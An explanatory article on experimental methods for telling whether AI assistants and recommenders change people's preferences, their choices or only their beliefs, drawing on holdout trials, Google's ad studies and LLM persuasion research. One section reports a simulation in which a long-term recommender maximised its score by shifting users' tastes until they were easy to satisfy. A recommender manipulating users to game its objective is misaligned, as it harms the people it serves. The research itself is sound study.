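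The study can't rule out a moderate effect, since AI advice could have changed average donations by anything from about £10 less to £1 more. The advisers also weren't told to push donations up or down. When the AI named an amount, it suggested £37 on average, close to what people gave without advice. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A test of the model without users would have suggested a much stronger push towards giving.

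An assistant can also leave people with a worse choice even when nobody has told it to favour any option. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people search several thousand New York events using ordinary filters, a chatbot or both, with a chance to win tickets to the event they picked. The researchers then measured how much each person valued their event, using a method that rewards honest answers. People with both tools valued their event about 22% more than people with only the chatbot, and the chatbot-only group spent 26% longer searching. Adding the chatbot to the filters made no significant difference.

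Without a menu of categories, chatbot users often searched too narrowly or asked for events that weren't in the catalogue. They also tended to take one of the first suggestions, and users who did so valued their event less. The order of a chatbot's suggestions could therefore considerably influence what people choose. But the researchers didn't randomise the order, and the closest matches came first, so some people may have picked an early suggestion because it was what they had asked for.

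## When has a preference changed, and not only a choice?

The sponsored-book experiment measured what people picked while a chatbot was promoting something to them. If suggestions have changed what people want, the change should still be there when nobody is suggesting anything. Testing for it takes two stages:

1. For three months, the assistant suggests a Thai restaurant every Friday to a random half of its users and suggests nothing to the other half.
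2. The assistant then stops making suggestions to anyone, and an analyst counts how many people in each half eat Thai food on the Fridays that follow.

Suppose that during the three months, 30% of the first half and 24% of the second half eat Thai food on a typical Friday. If both halves are at 24% after the suggestions stop, the suggestions had only a choice effect. If the first half falls only to 26% while the second stays at 24%, 2 points of the 6-point difference remain and could be a preference effect. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 7,400 users in each half, compared with 850 for the original 6 points.

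The comparison has to include everyone who started the trial. If the suggestions annoyed some users enough that they stopped using the assistant, the users left in the group that received suggestions would be the ones who liked them. Comparing only those users with the holdout could make it look as if the suggestions had changed people's tastes.

### How Google measured learned behaviour

Google used a two-stage design to find out whether people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, an effect it called "ads blindness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running an ordinary trial for longer didn't work. In such a trial, one group gets the current system and the other gets a changed one. After three months, the difference between the groups combines the immediate effect of the change with whatever users have learned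 from it. The immediate effect also shifts with the seasons and with software updates, and even small shifts can hide the learning.

Google's solution was to add a period at each end of the trial:

1. In the pre-period, both groups get A, which shows whether they behave alike to begin with.
2. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group gets B and the other stays on A.
3. In the post-period, both groups get A again. Any difference between them now comes from what they experienced earlier.

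The post-period works only if both groups really do get the same system, which isn't the case if an assistant has spent three months adapting to one of them. It also produces no results until the treatment is over. To follow the learning as it happened, Google added a second experiment with B. The company identified users by cookies, small files that recognise a returning browser. Every day, it drew a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally got A, and gave them B for that day only. Google called this the "cookie-cookie-day" design. On any given day, there are three groups to compare:

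| Group | Earlier days | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | B | B |
| One-day | A | B |
| Control | A | A |

The long-term and one-day groups see the same thing today, so any difference between them is due to what they saw before. The difference between the one-day and control groups is the immediate effect of B. Suppose that on the twelfth Friday, 27% of the long-term group book the suggested restaurant, compared with 30% of the one-day group and 24% of the control group. The suggestion still has an immediate effect of 6 points, but the long-term group has learned to ignore some suggestions, which reduces the effect by 3 points. An ordinary trial would measure only the net effect of 3 points, without separating the two effects that produced it.

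For an assistant, the daily comparison measures whether people have become more or less responsive to suggestions, because both groups are getting them. Someone who has come to trust the assistant may accept more Thai suggestions without wanting Thai food any more than before. A post-period with no suggestions is a better test of what people want.

Google tested ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on caused this shift. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

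Cookies are an imperfect way to follow people for months. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among the problems with long trials, since people who delete their cookies drop out of their group. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this bias is unlikely to explain their results, because there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict it.

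### Beliefs and tastes

Ads blindness is a lasting change in behaviour, but probably not in taste. People who have clicked on several bad advertisements still want the same things as before, but they expect the next one to be bad too, so they click less often.

The same ambiguity affects most ways of measuring a preference:

| Measure | Example | What could change it without a change in taste |
|---|---|---|
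| Later unaided choice | What Maria eats when nobody suggests anything | She now knows a good Thai restaurant |
| Willingness to pay | The most she would pay for a Thai dinner | She now expects the food to be better |
| Stated values | How important she says it is to try new things | The subject is fresh in her mind |
| Beliefs about quality | The rating she expects to give the meal | She has read more reviews |

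The last measure is useful because it captures beliefs directly. If it changes as much as the others, beliefs may explain the whole effect. At MovieLens, for example, recommendations moved users' expected ratings slightly towards the site's predictions, which is a change in belief. Willingness to pay at least requires people to give something up. The choice between a book and $1 in the sponsored-book experiment was a crude test of willingness to pay, with only one price.

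A simple model shows how beliefs and tastes can be separated. Suppose Maria cares about spicy food and good service, and scores a restaurant like this:

score = weight on spice × how spicy she thinks the food is + weight on service × how good she thinks the service is

She gives each a weight of one-half. She thinks the Thai restaurant deserves 9 for spice and 5 for service, and that her usual pizzeria deserves 5 for spice and 9 for service. Both restaurants score 7. After a month of suggestions, the Thai restaurant scores 8, which could have happened in two ways:

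| | Thai restaurant | Pizzeria |
|---|---|---|
| Before the suggestions | 7 | 7 |
| She now thinks the Thai service deserves 7 | 8 | 7 |
| She now gives spice a weight of three-quarters | 8 | 6 |

An experimenter can tell a changed belief from a changed taste by asking about the pizzeria, which the assistant never mentioned, but not by asking only about the Thai restaurant. The experimenter could also give both groups the same information, such as by having everyone eat at both restaurants. If the difference between the groups then disappears, it was a difference in beliefs. This matters to anyone who wants to undo the effect, because accurate information can correct a mistaken belief but may not reverse a changed taste.

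Many studies of recommender systems don't try to distinguish a changed preference from a changed choice. Cai, Feng and colleagues, in *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, use past records to estimate how recommending one item affects whether users later like another. They allow any feedback users give when the system recommends the second item, including a click, to count as liking it. A positive result could therefore mean that the first recommendation changed users' tastes, taught them something or made them trust the system.

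### People who had no preference before

Maria may never have compared Thai and Vietnamese food until someone asks which she prefers. Psychologists say that people *construct* such preferences on the spot, from whatever comes to mind. In that case, she had no earlier preference for the assistant to change.

A randomised trial still works, because it doesn't require knowing what people wanted beforehand. It compares the final preferences of people who got suggestions with those of people who didn't. But a difference may mean that the suggestions shaped a new preference rather than replaced an old one. Asking about preferences at the start can make these two cases harder to tell apart, since the question itself may prompt people to form a preference. An experimenter can check for this effect by asking only a random half of the participants at the start.

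It's also unclear which moment shows someone's real preference. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer right after the conversation, and again when it detects a related event, such as an email confirming a trip. The study was tiny and had no control group. Eight people used the extension for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 recorded conversations led to a second rating. When people changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them, often after checking other sources or looking at their options again. The second rating reflects more information, so it may be a better guide to what helped the user, though not to what the user wanted at the time.

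### When the method creates the change

People's ratings or rankings can differ before and after a choice even when nobody's preferences have changed. This problem affects decades of research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In a design the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

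Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that rankings are imprecise and that a choice provides further information about what someone liked all along. Suppose 1,000 people have fixed tastes, and half of them prefer Thai food to pizza. Each time they answer a question or choose a meal, they go with their true preference 80% of the time. In a first survey, 500 people say they prefer pizza, but 100 of them really prefer Thai food. All 500 then choose a meal and answer the survey again:

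| Meal chosen | People | Of these, really prefer Thai | Say they prefer Thai in the second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 160 | 80 | 80 (50%) |
| Pizza | 340 | 20 | 80 (24%) |

Nobody's taste changed, but an analyst could easily conclude that eating Thai food had won over half of the people who tried it. The people who chose Thai food were more likely to have preferred it from the start, and the first survey had misclassified many of them. A company would make the same mistake if it surveyed the users who accepted a suggestion and concluded that they had grown fonder of what they accepted. It can avoid this by comparing users according to what the assistant randomly suggested to them, whether or not they accepted it. If tastes were fixed, 32% of each group would say they prefer Thai food in the second survey.

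Chen and Risen apply the same reasoning to an experiment in which children picked one of two stickers they had rated equally, then chose between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the experimenters inferred that rejecting it had made them like it less. But if a child has a fixed ranking of stickers A, B and C and picks A over B, that ranking must be ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of the three, so we'd expect children to choose B close to 33% of the time even if their tastes didn't change.

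To measure how much rankings shift without any effect of choosing, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose between the two rankings, and half chose after the second, when the choice could no longer affect the rankings. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places for students who chose between rankings and by 1.75 places for those who chose afterward. In a second study, 100 students expected to take home the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for those who chose between rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterward, so about half of the apparent change occurred even when students had not yet chosen. The other half may be a real effect of choosing, but it could also be chance (p = 0.06).

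Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the traditional design always produces spreading when preferences are fixed. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi give a counterexample showing that this isn't true in general, but they agree that the design is flawed. They also cite better experiments that still find an effect. In one, the experimenters decided the "choices" in advance and made participants believe that they had chosen for themselves, so the choices contained no information about anyone's tastes. People still came to prefer what they thought they had picked. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2009) reports a redesigned experiment that found no such change. Choosing probably does affect preferences somewhat, but the older studies don't reliably show how much.

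### Opinions after writing with an assistant

Several experiments have measured what people think after an AI system has stopped making suggestions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

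*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift in attitudes in two further experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom didn't notice the suggestions were biased. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

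The surveys contained no suggestions, so these results show more than an effect on choices. But participants took the surveys straight after writing, and AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) notes that the first team had not yet studied how long the effect lasts. An opinion about whether social media is good for society also depends heavily on beliefs about what social media does. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the assistant shifts opinions partly by determining which ideas people consider. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. The study describes its evidence as "not strictly causal".

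### Values after one conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values instead of opinions, and did so twice after the conversation. The 200 American participants each wrote advice on three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they answered a questionnaire about what matters to them. A score compared how much they valued personal interests, such as achievement and independence, with how much they valued other people and tradition.

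Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma. For each model, the researchers calculated:

effect = change in score since the first dilemma among people who talked to the model − the same change among people who read the text

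After the conversation, people's priorities had moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Glass's d, calculated here by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of everyone's scores after the first dilemma, was 0.37 to 0.51, usually considered small to medium. After the third dilemma, the shift was between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The median session lasted 29 minutes, so the effect had mostly gone within minutes.

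About a third of the narrowing between the second and third dilemmas came from the control group, whose scores drifted towards personal interests throughout the session. Without that group, the people who talked to a model would have seemed to keep part of the effect. But with 50 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller lasting effect.

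The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of what the models said, because the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the text. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reflection could have contributed.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found effects that lasted longer. They gave one version of GPT-4o a moral outlook based on rules that forbid some acts whatever the result, and another version an outlook based on consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, chosen at random, and judged each dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

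In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, and in the other ten it doesn't. The researchers used both kinds to estimate two separate tendencies:

consequence score = share of harmful acts rejected when they don't pay off − share rejected when they do

rule score = share rejected when they do pay off / (1 − consequence score)

If someone rejects nine of the ten harmful acts whose benefits don't outweigh the harm and five of the ten whose benefits do, their consequence score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and their rule score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

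| Difference between the two groups, in standard deviations (Cohen's d) | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Consequence score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight and conclude that people had internalised the models' principles. The differences shrank by about 40% and 25%, which seems more than slight, but they were still substantial after two weeks. The conclusion about principles is harder to support because people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. They could have remembered an argument about a particular case, or just their own last answer, without adopting the principle behind it. New dilemmas in the final round would have been a better test.

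This first study also had no group that judged the dilemmas without AI in the second round. A second study, with 274 people, included one. Compared with that group, the rule-based model raised rule scores by 0.77 standard deviations, and the consequence-based model raised consequence scores by 0.67. The researchers then asked about 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership. People whose rule scores were higher after talking to the rule-based model tended to be less willing to vote for the policies, which suggests that the effect extends beyond the dilemmas. But the researchers couldn't assign rule scores at random, so part of that link may reflect pre-existing differences between people. They also measured the link only on the day of the study.

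### Why some effects last longer than others

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one effect faded within minutes and the other lasted for weeks:

| | Value priorities | Moral outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the model | One conversation of up to ten minutes | 20 discussions, with about 49 exchanges per person |
| The model's role | Raised considerations without recommending anything | Reasoned from one moral principle |
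| Comparison group | Read a text written by AI | Talked to a model with the opposite outlook |
| Later test | A new dilemma and new questions | The same 20 dilemmas |

Rahman and colleagues explain their result with a distinction from psychology. People's overall ranking of values changes slowly, over years, but a situation can briefly bring some of those values to mind. On this account, the conversation made personal interests more prominent while people were thinking about one dilemma, and the next dilemma brought other values to mind instead. Even a brief effect can matter if someone makes an important decision while it lasts.

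The amount of contact probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Shifts in values don't always fade quickly either. The same review mentions a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were detectable four weeks later. Both cases suggest effects last longer when someone is arguing for a particular view, perhaps because people remember the arguments.

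The choice of test may matter as much as whether the model argues for a view. People can reuse what they remember if the test repeats the same dilemmas, but not if it uses new ones. Comparing two models that influence people in opposite directions also produces a larger difference than comparing either with a neutral group. An experimenter could measure how much each factor contributes by randomising whether the model argues for a view and whether the later test uses old or new cases.

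### Forecasting changes in preference

These experiments can detect a change only after it has happened. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, proposes a way for a company to forecast changes before it launches a recommender:

1. Take past records of which items users saw and which they chose.
2. Train a neural network to infer each user's tastes at every step, so that the inferred tastes predict the user's next choice.
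3. Simulate how those tastes would develop under the new recommender, feeding each simulated choice back into the network.
4. Do the same with a recommender that picks items at random, and compare the results.

The last step provides the baseline. Carroll and colleagues call the preference changes that occur under random recommendations "natural" shifts, and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender.

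They tested the idea entirely on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. These users gradually adopted tastes that were easier to satisfy with the items they expected to see. One recommender maximised the immediate match between items and tastes, and another maximised the match over the long term. A third also aimed for the long term, but got credit for choosing items that suited users' starting tastes and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The table shows how well the chosen items matched each set of tastes, with higher scores meaning a better match:

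| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Their starting tastes | Their tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best on the usual measure, in the first column. But it did so by changing users' tastes until they were easy to satisfy, and the items it led users to choose had no value to them by their original standards. The third recommender scored somewhat lower on the first measure but did far better on the other two. It also did better overall when the researchers trained it using the neural network's forecasts instead of the simulated users.

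Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that some tastes were easier to satisfy than others. It therefore shows that a recommender can benefit from changing users' tastes, but not that real recommenders do. Random recommendations also changed users' tastes in the simulation, in a different direction from the other recommenders, so they don't show how tastes would develop without recommendations. A company that can withhold suggestions at random could measure a truer baseline directly.

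The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because the network has no data on anyone's tastes. In the simulation, it performed well even when this assumption was somewhat wrong, but real users are harder to model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preference changes may depend on people's beliefs about the world, and that people may not have fixed preferences at any given moment. Real records also have the problem of the two urn-and-taste models from earlier. If a recommender chose items using information the network lacks, the network could treat a taste someone always had as one that the recommendations produced.

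## When does a holdout give the wrong answer?

Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start of a trial, but they may not stay comparable. The recommender may adapt to one group, people in different groups may influence each other, and some people may leave. Any of these can make the measured uplift too large or too small, and adding more users doesn't correct the error.

### When the recommender changes instead of the user

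In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes what happened when the platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users for about a week. If someone in that group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the videos' scores until one appeared. Each person therefore got at most one boosted reminder, while a typical user sees about 400 videos a day.

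The reminders had the opposite of the intended effect. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group during the campaign, and still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended. Only 18% of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those who saw one must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate it at 93% of the average user's late-night use. But about a third of users never opened the app at night, while people who saw a boosted reminder were already watching. Relative to their own usual viewing, the increase was probably smaller.

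Luo and colleagues think the difference outlasted the campaign mainly because the recommender changed, even though a lasting difference looks like a preference effect. On their account, the recommender had shown some people too few celebrity videos for them to find out that they liked them. The reminders prompted responses that revealed this existing interest, and the recommender then showed these people more celebrity videos.

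To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

After the campaign, the recommender showed treated users more games, anime and sports, which people who like celebrity videos also tend to watch, and fewer videos about books and cars. This supports Luo and colleagues' account. The share of recommended videos that people played also rose in almost every category, which could mean that the recommender was choosing better videos within each category or that people had come to like the platform more. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same, which is evidence against the second explanation, though they can't fully exclude it.

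There are other reasons to doubt that the change in the feed caused the extra viewing. The change was small, with games going from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommended videos. Celebrity videos gained less than games or anime did, although the reminders were supposed to have revealed a taste for celebrities. The platform also considers the time of day when it ranks videos, so people may have seen a different mix just because they stayed up later. The new mix would then be partly a result of the extra viewing, not its cause. Even so, the 3.6% doesn't show that users' tastes changed, because the two groups were no longer getting the same feed.

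### Separating user learning from system learning

Google's cookie-cookie-day design has the same weakness. It compares people who have had a change for months with people who get it for a single day. If the system is personalised, it has also had months to adapt to the first group. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, show that the comparison then gives a biased estimate of user learning (changes in how people respond) because it also picks up system learning (changes in what the system shows them). They correct for this by also intervening in the personalisation.

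For the restaurant assistant, an experimenter could save each user's profile before the trial. After three months of Thai suggestions for half of the users, the assistant goes back to choosing its own suggestions for everyone. A random part of the treated half gets suggestions based on the saved profile, and the rest get suggestions based on the updated one. The results might be:

| Earlier Fridays | Profile the assistant now uses | Eat Thai food |
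|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | Saved before the trial | 24% |
| Thai suggestions | Saved before the trial | 25% |
| Thai suggestions | Updated during the trial | 28% |

Without the middle row, an analyst would see a lasting effect of 4 points and might attribute all of it to changes in users. Those changes account for 1 point, and the assistant's new knowledge of users accounts for the other 3. An analyst could also miss a real change in taste. If people had grown tired of Thai food while the assistant suggested it more often, the two effects could cancel out.

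Saved profiles make the suggestions worse because the profiles leave out what people have liked since they were saved. A post-period with no suggestions avoids the problem, but a video feed can't have one because it has to show something.

### Switching suggestions off doesn't undo them

Companies often run holdouts by taking suggestions away from people who already get them. This measures the effect of removing suggestions, which may be much smaller than the effect of introducing them.

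Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed, which selected posts for them, and a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. About three-quarters of the 4,965 Americans in the main sample had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

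| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched | Algorithmic users who stayed | Algorithmic users who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Were negative about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

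Switching X's feed algorithm on made a combined index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off had no detectable effect. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change. The shift is small by the usual conventions, but Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, points out in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that it took only seven weeks.

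When people switched the algorithm off, the index rose by 0.02. It should have fallen by about 0.12 if removing the algorithm simply reversed its effect, and the two estimates are precise enough that chance doesn't easily explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was switched off. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't.

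However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two experiments involved different kinds of people. The results held up when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality, and reweighting can't correct for traits nobody measured.

A researcher who had run only the second experiment might have concluded that the algorithm has no political influence. A study during the 2020 American election replaced algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on attitudes.

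For an assistant, the equivalent of a followed account could be a saved restaurant or a habit. A holdout of existing users can correctly measure the effect of the next month of suggestions, but it understates the effect the assistant has had since people started using it. To measure that, a company has to assign people before they get their first suggestion, either when they sign up or when it launches the feature. Once everyone has the feature, the company can do this only for new users.

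### Shared data, friends and full restaurants

Holdouts also fail when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which is called interference. This can happen when both groups share data. *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) describes a test of a change to Amazon's search that showed new products more often to learn which ones shoppers liked. If treated shoppers who search for "running shoes" click on a new shoe, its click rate for that search goes up. Amazon uses the same click rates to rank products for the control group, so the control group soon sees the shoe too.

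When Amazon randomised by user, the change appeared to have no effect on purchases (−0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21% to 0.17%). The researchers then randomised by search phrase, so that everyone who typed "running shoes" got the same version, and purchases rose by 0.66% (0.28% to 1.03%). The first trial missed the benefit because it had spread to both groups. However, randomising by search phrase misses any effect on what the same shopper searches for next.

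Shared data usually makes the two groups more alike, so the measured effect is too small. Luo and colleagues expect the same bias in the sleep-reminder trial, though only a tenth of users were treated, which limits how much the control group's feeds could have changed. But the error doesn't always go in that direction. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) finds that two recommenders can gain unequally from each other's data. The paper also reports signs of shared-data bias in a live test on a large recommender, where the treatment promoted recent content in some countries. Users in control countries engaged more with the promoted content if viewing habits in their country were similar to those in the treated countries.

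They compare three ways to keep the groups apart:

| Design | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise clusters | People with similar interests all get the same recommender | Some data still crosses between clusters |
| Separate the training data | Each recommender learns only from its own group | Both have less to learn from and perform worse |
| Separate users and items | Each group also sees only its own part of the catalogue | There are fewer items to recommend as well |

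The second design is especially risky with a small holdout. If 5% of users get an alternative recommender that learns only from them, it will perform badly for lack of data, making the company's usual recommender look better than it is. To avoid this, the company can train a copy of its usual recommender on another 5% of users and compare the two small groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data but weighting each record by how likely it is to have come from the group in question. Brennan and colleagues point out that companies may find those probabilities hard to estimate.

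People can also pass a suggestion from one group to the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of control users who buy a product because they heard about it from friends in the treatment group. If Maria gets the restaurant suggestion and invites a friend from the holdout, the friend's booking counts towards the baseline. If such invitations raise the holdout's booking rate from 24% to 26%, the measured uplift drops from 6 points to 4.

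Competition for something scarce has the opposite effect. Suppose each group has 100 users and the restaurant has 48 tables. Without suggestions, 24 people in each group would book, which fills the restaurant. If the suggestion leads 30 treated users to book before anyone else does, only 18 tables are left for the holdout. The measured uplift is 12 points, but the restaurant still has 48 bookings, and giving everyone the suggestion would not add any.

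Sellers may react too. A restaurant that gets busier because of suggestions might raise its prices, which would put off people in both groups. To include such effects, a company can randomise whole cities, so that people who share friends, tables and prices are mostly in the same group. But a trial with 40 cities has only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them. The company can instead switch suggestions on and off for everyone at once (a switchback design). This keeps friends in the same group, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next.

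### Held-out users who get help elsewhere

People in the holdout, whose assistant doesn't suggest a restaurant, can ask another assistant. If a third of them do, and the other assistant suggests the same restaurant with the same effect, the holdout's booking rate rises to 26% and the measured uplift falls to 4 points. That is the right answer for a company deciding whether to keep its own feature, because users could still ask rival assistants if the company dropped it. But it is too low for a regulator who wants to know how much AI suggestions influence people overall.

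If the experimenter knows how many people went elsewhere, dividing by the difference in exposure corrects the estimate:

effect of getting a suggestion from any assistant = 4 points / (1 − 1/3) = 6 points

This assumes that rival suggestions work equally well and that the people who look for them respond like everyone else. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, people who ask elsewhere may care more about the answer. In the X trial, participants could return to the other feed with one click, and about 85% said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed. Correcting for switching barely changed the estimates.

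People who depend on an assistant may not agree to go without it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while measuring how much AI tools speed up programmers (METR, 2026). In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In its next trial, which began that August with 57 developers, METR again had them propose their own tasks and then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

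By then, more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Among developers who had also been in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%.

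METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are the ones AI helps most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed to developers' refusals to join. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would prevent selective choice of tasks but would probably lead even more developers to refuse.

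This trial measured working time rather than choices, but an assistant's holdout could fail in the same way. If the holdout is made up of users who volunteer to give up suggestions, most of them will be people who don't rely on suggestions, and the measured uplift will be lower than the true uplift for everyone else.

### When one group loses more people

Suppose the restaurant assistant is part of a booking app, and the suggestions annoy a quarter of the treated group so much that they delete it. Each group started with 1,000 users:

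| | Still use the app | Book, among those who still use it | Bookings through the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 750 | 30% | 225 |
| Holdout | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |

An analyst who looks only at active users still finds an uplift of 6 points, although the suggestions have cost the app 15 bookings.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, simulate a similar case, in which a streaming service adds advertisements between programmes. In the first week, viewers click on more advertisements. In the long run, the effect on clicks among the remaining viewers is almost zero, so the change looks harmless. But the total number of clicks falls, because the advertisements have driven people away. Their correction multiplies two curves for each group and adds up the result over time:

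total value = sum over time of (clicks per remaining user × share of users who remain)

This works for a company that wants to maximise clicks or bookings. But it doesn't show what the people who left would have chosen or come to like, which matters more for studying preferences. An analyst can instead calculate how much the missing people could change the result. In the X trial, 22.7% of those who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. To make the groups comparable, an analyst can remove about 2% of the remaining people who kept their feed, and calculate the effect twice, once without those who gave the most conservative answers and once without those who gave the most liberal ones. The two results, called Lee bounds, give a range for the effect, provided that having to switch never made anyone less likely to drop out. Gauthier and colleagues used this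 method and concluded that dropout doesn't explain their findings.

### Effects that take months to appear

A short trial can understate an effect that builds up slowly. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month trial at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which more advertising led people to listen less. The effect was three times as large as a one-month trial would have suggested.

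*The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports something similar for Freadom, an app that teaches English to Indian children. In a randomised trial with 7,750 students, personalised recommendations in one section raised engagement with that section by 60%. During five months of normal use, the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large. That estimate compares students just above and just below an eligibility threshold, so both the students and the method differ from the trial's. The recommender may also have improved as it gathered more data, which would be another example of system learning.

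Other effects shrink. At the video platform, the rise in total viewing time faded from about 2% during the campaign to nothing detectable after six weeks. A short trial can therefore be wrong in either direction. Simionato and colleagues extend short trials by fitting a curve that levels off, such as:

uplift after t weeks = 3 + 3 × e^(−t/2)

Here the uplift starts at 6 points, falls to about 3.4 after four weeks and settles at 3. The forecast is reliable only if the assumed shape of the curve is right. If people start to tire of an assistant's suggestions after six months, data from the first four weeks won't show it.

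### Facebook's holdout from advertising

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no advertisements to a randomly chosen group of users. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied this group in 2022, it contained 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. Facebook assigns people when they open an account, so those in the holdout haven't already seen years of its advertisements. This avoids the problem with removing something from existing users and leaves plenty of time for slow effects to appear.

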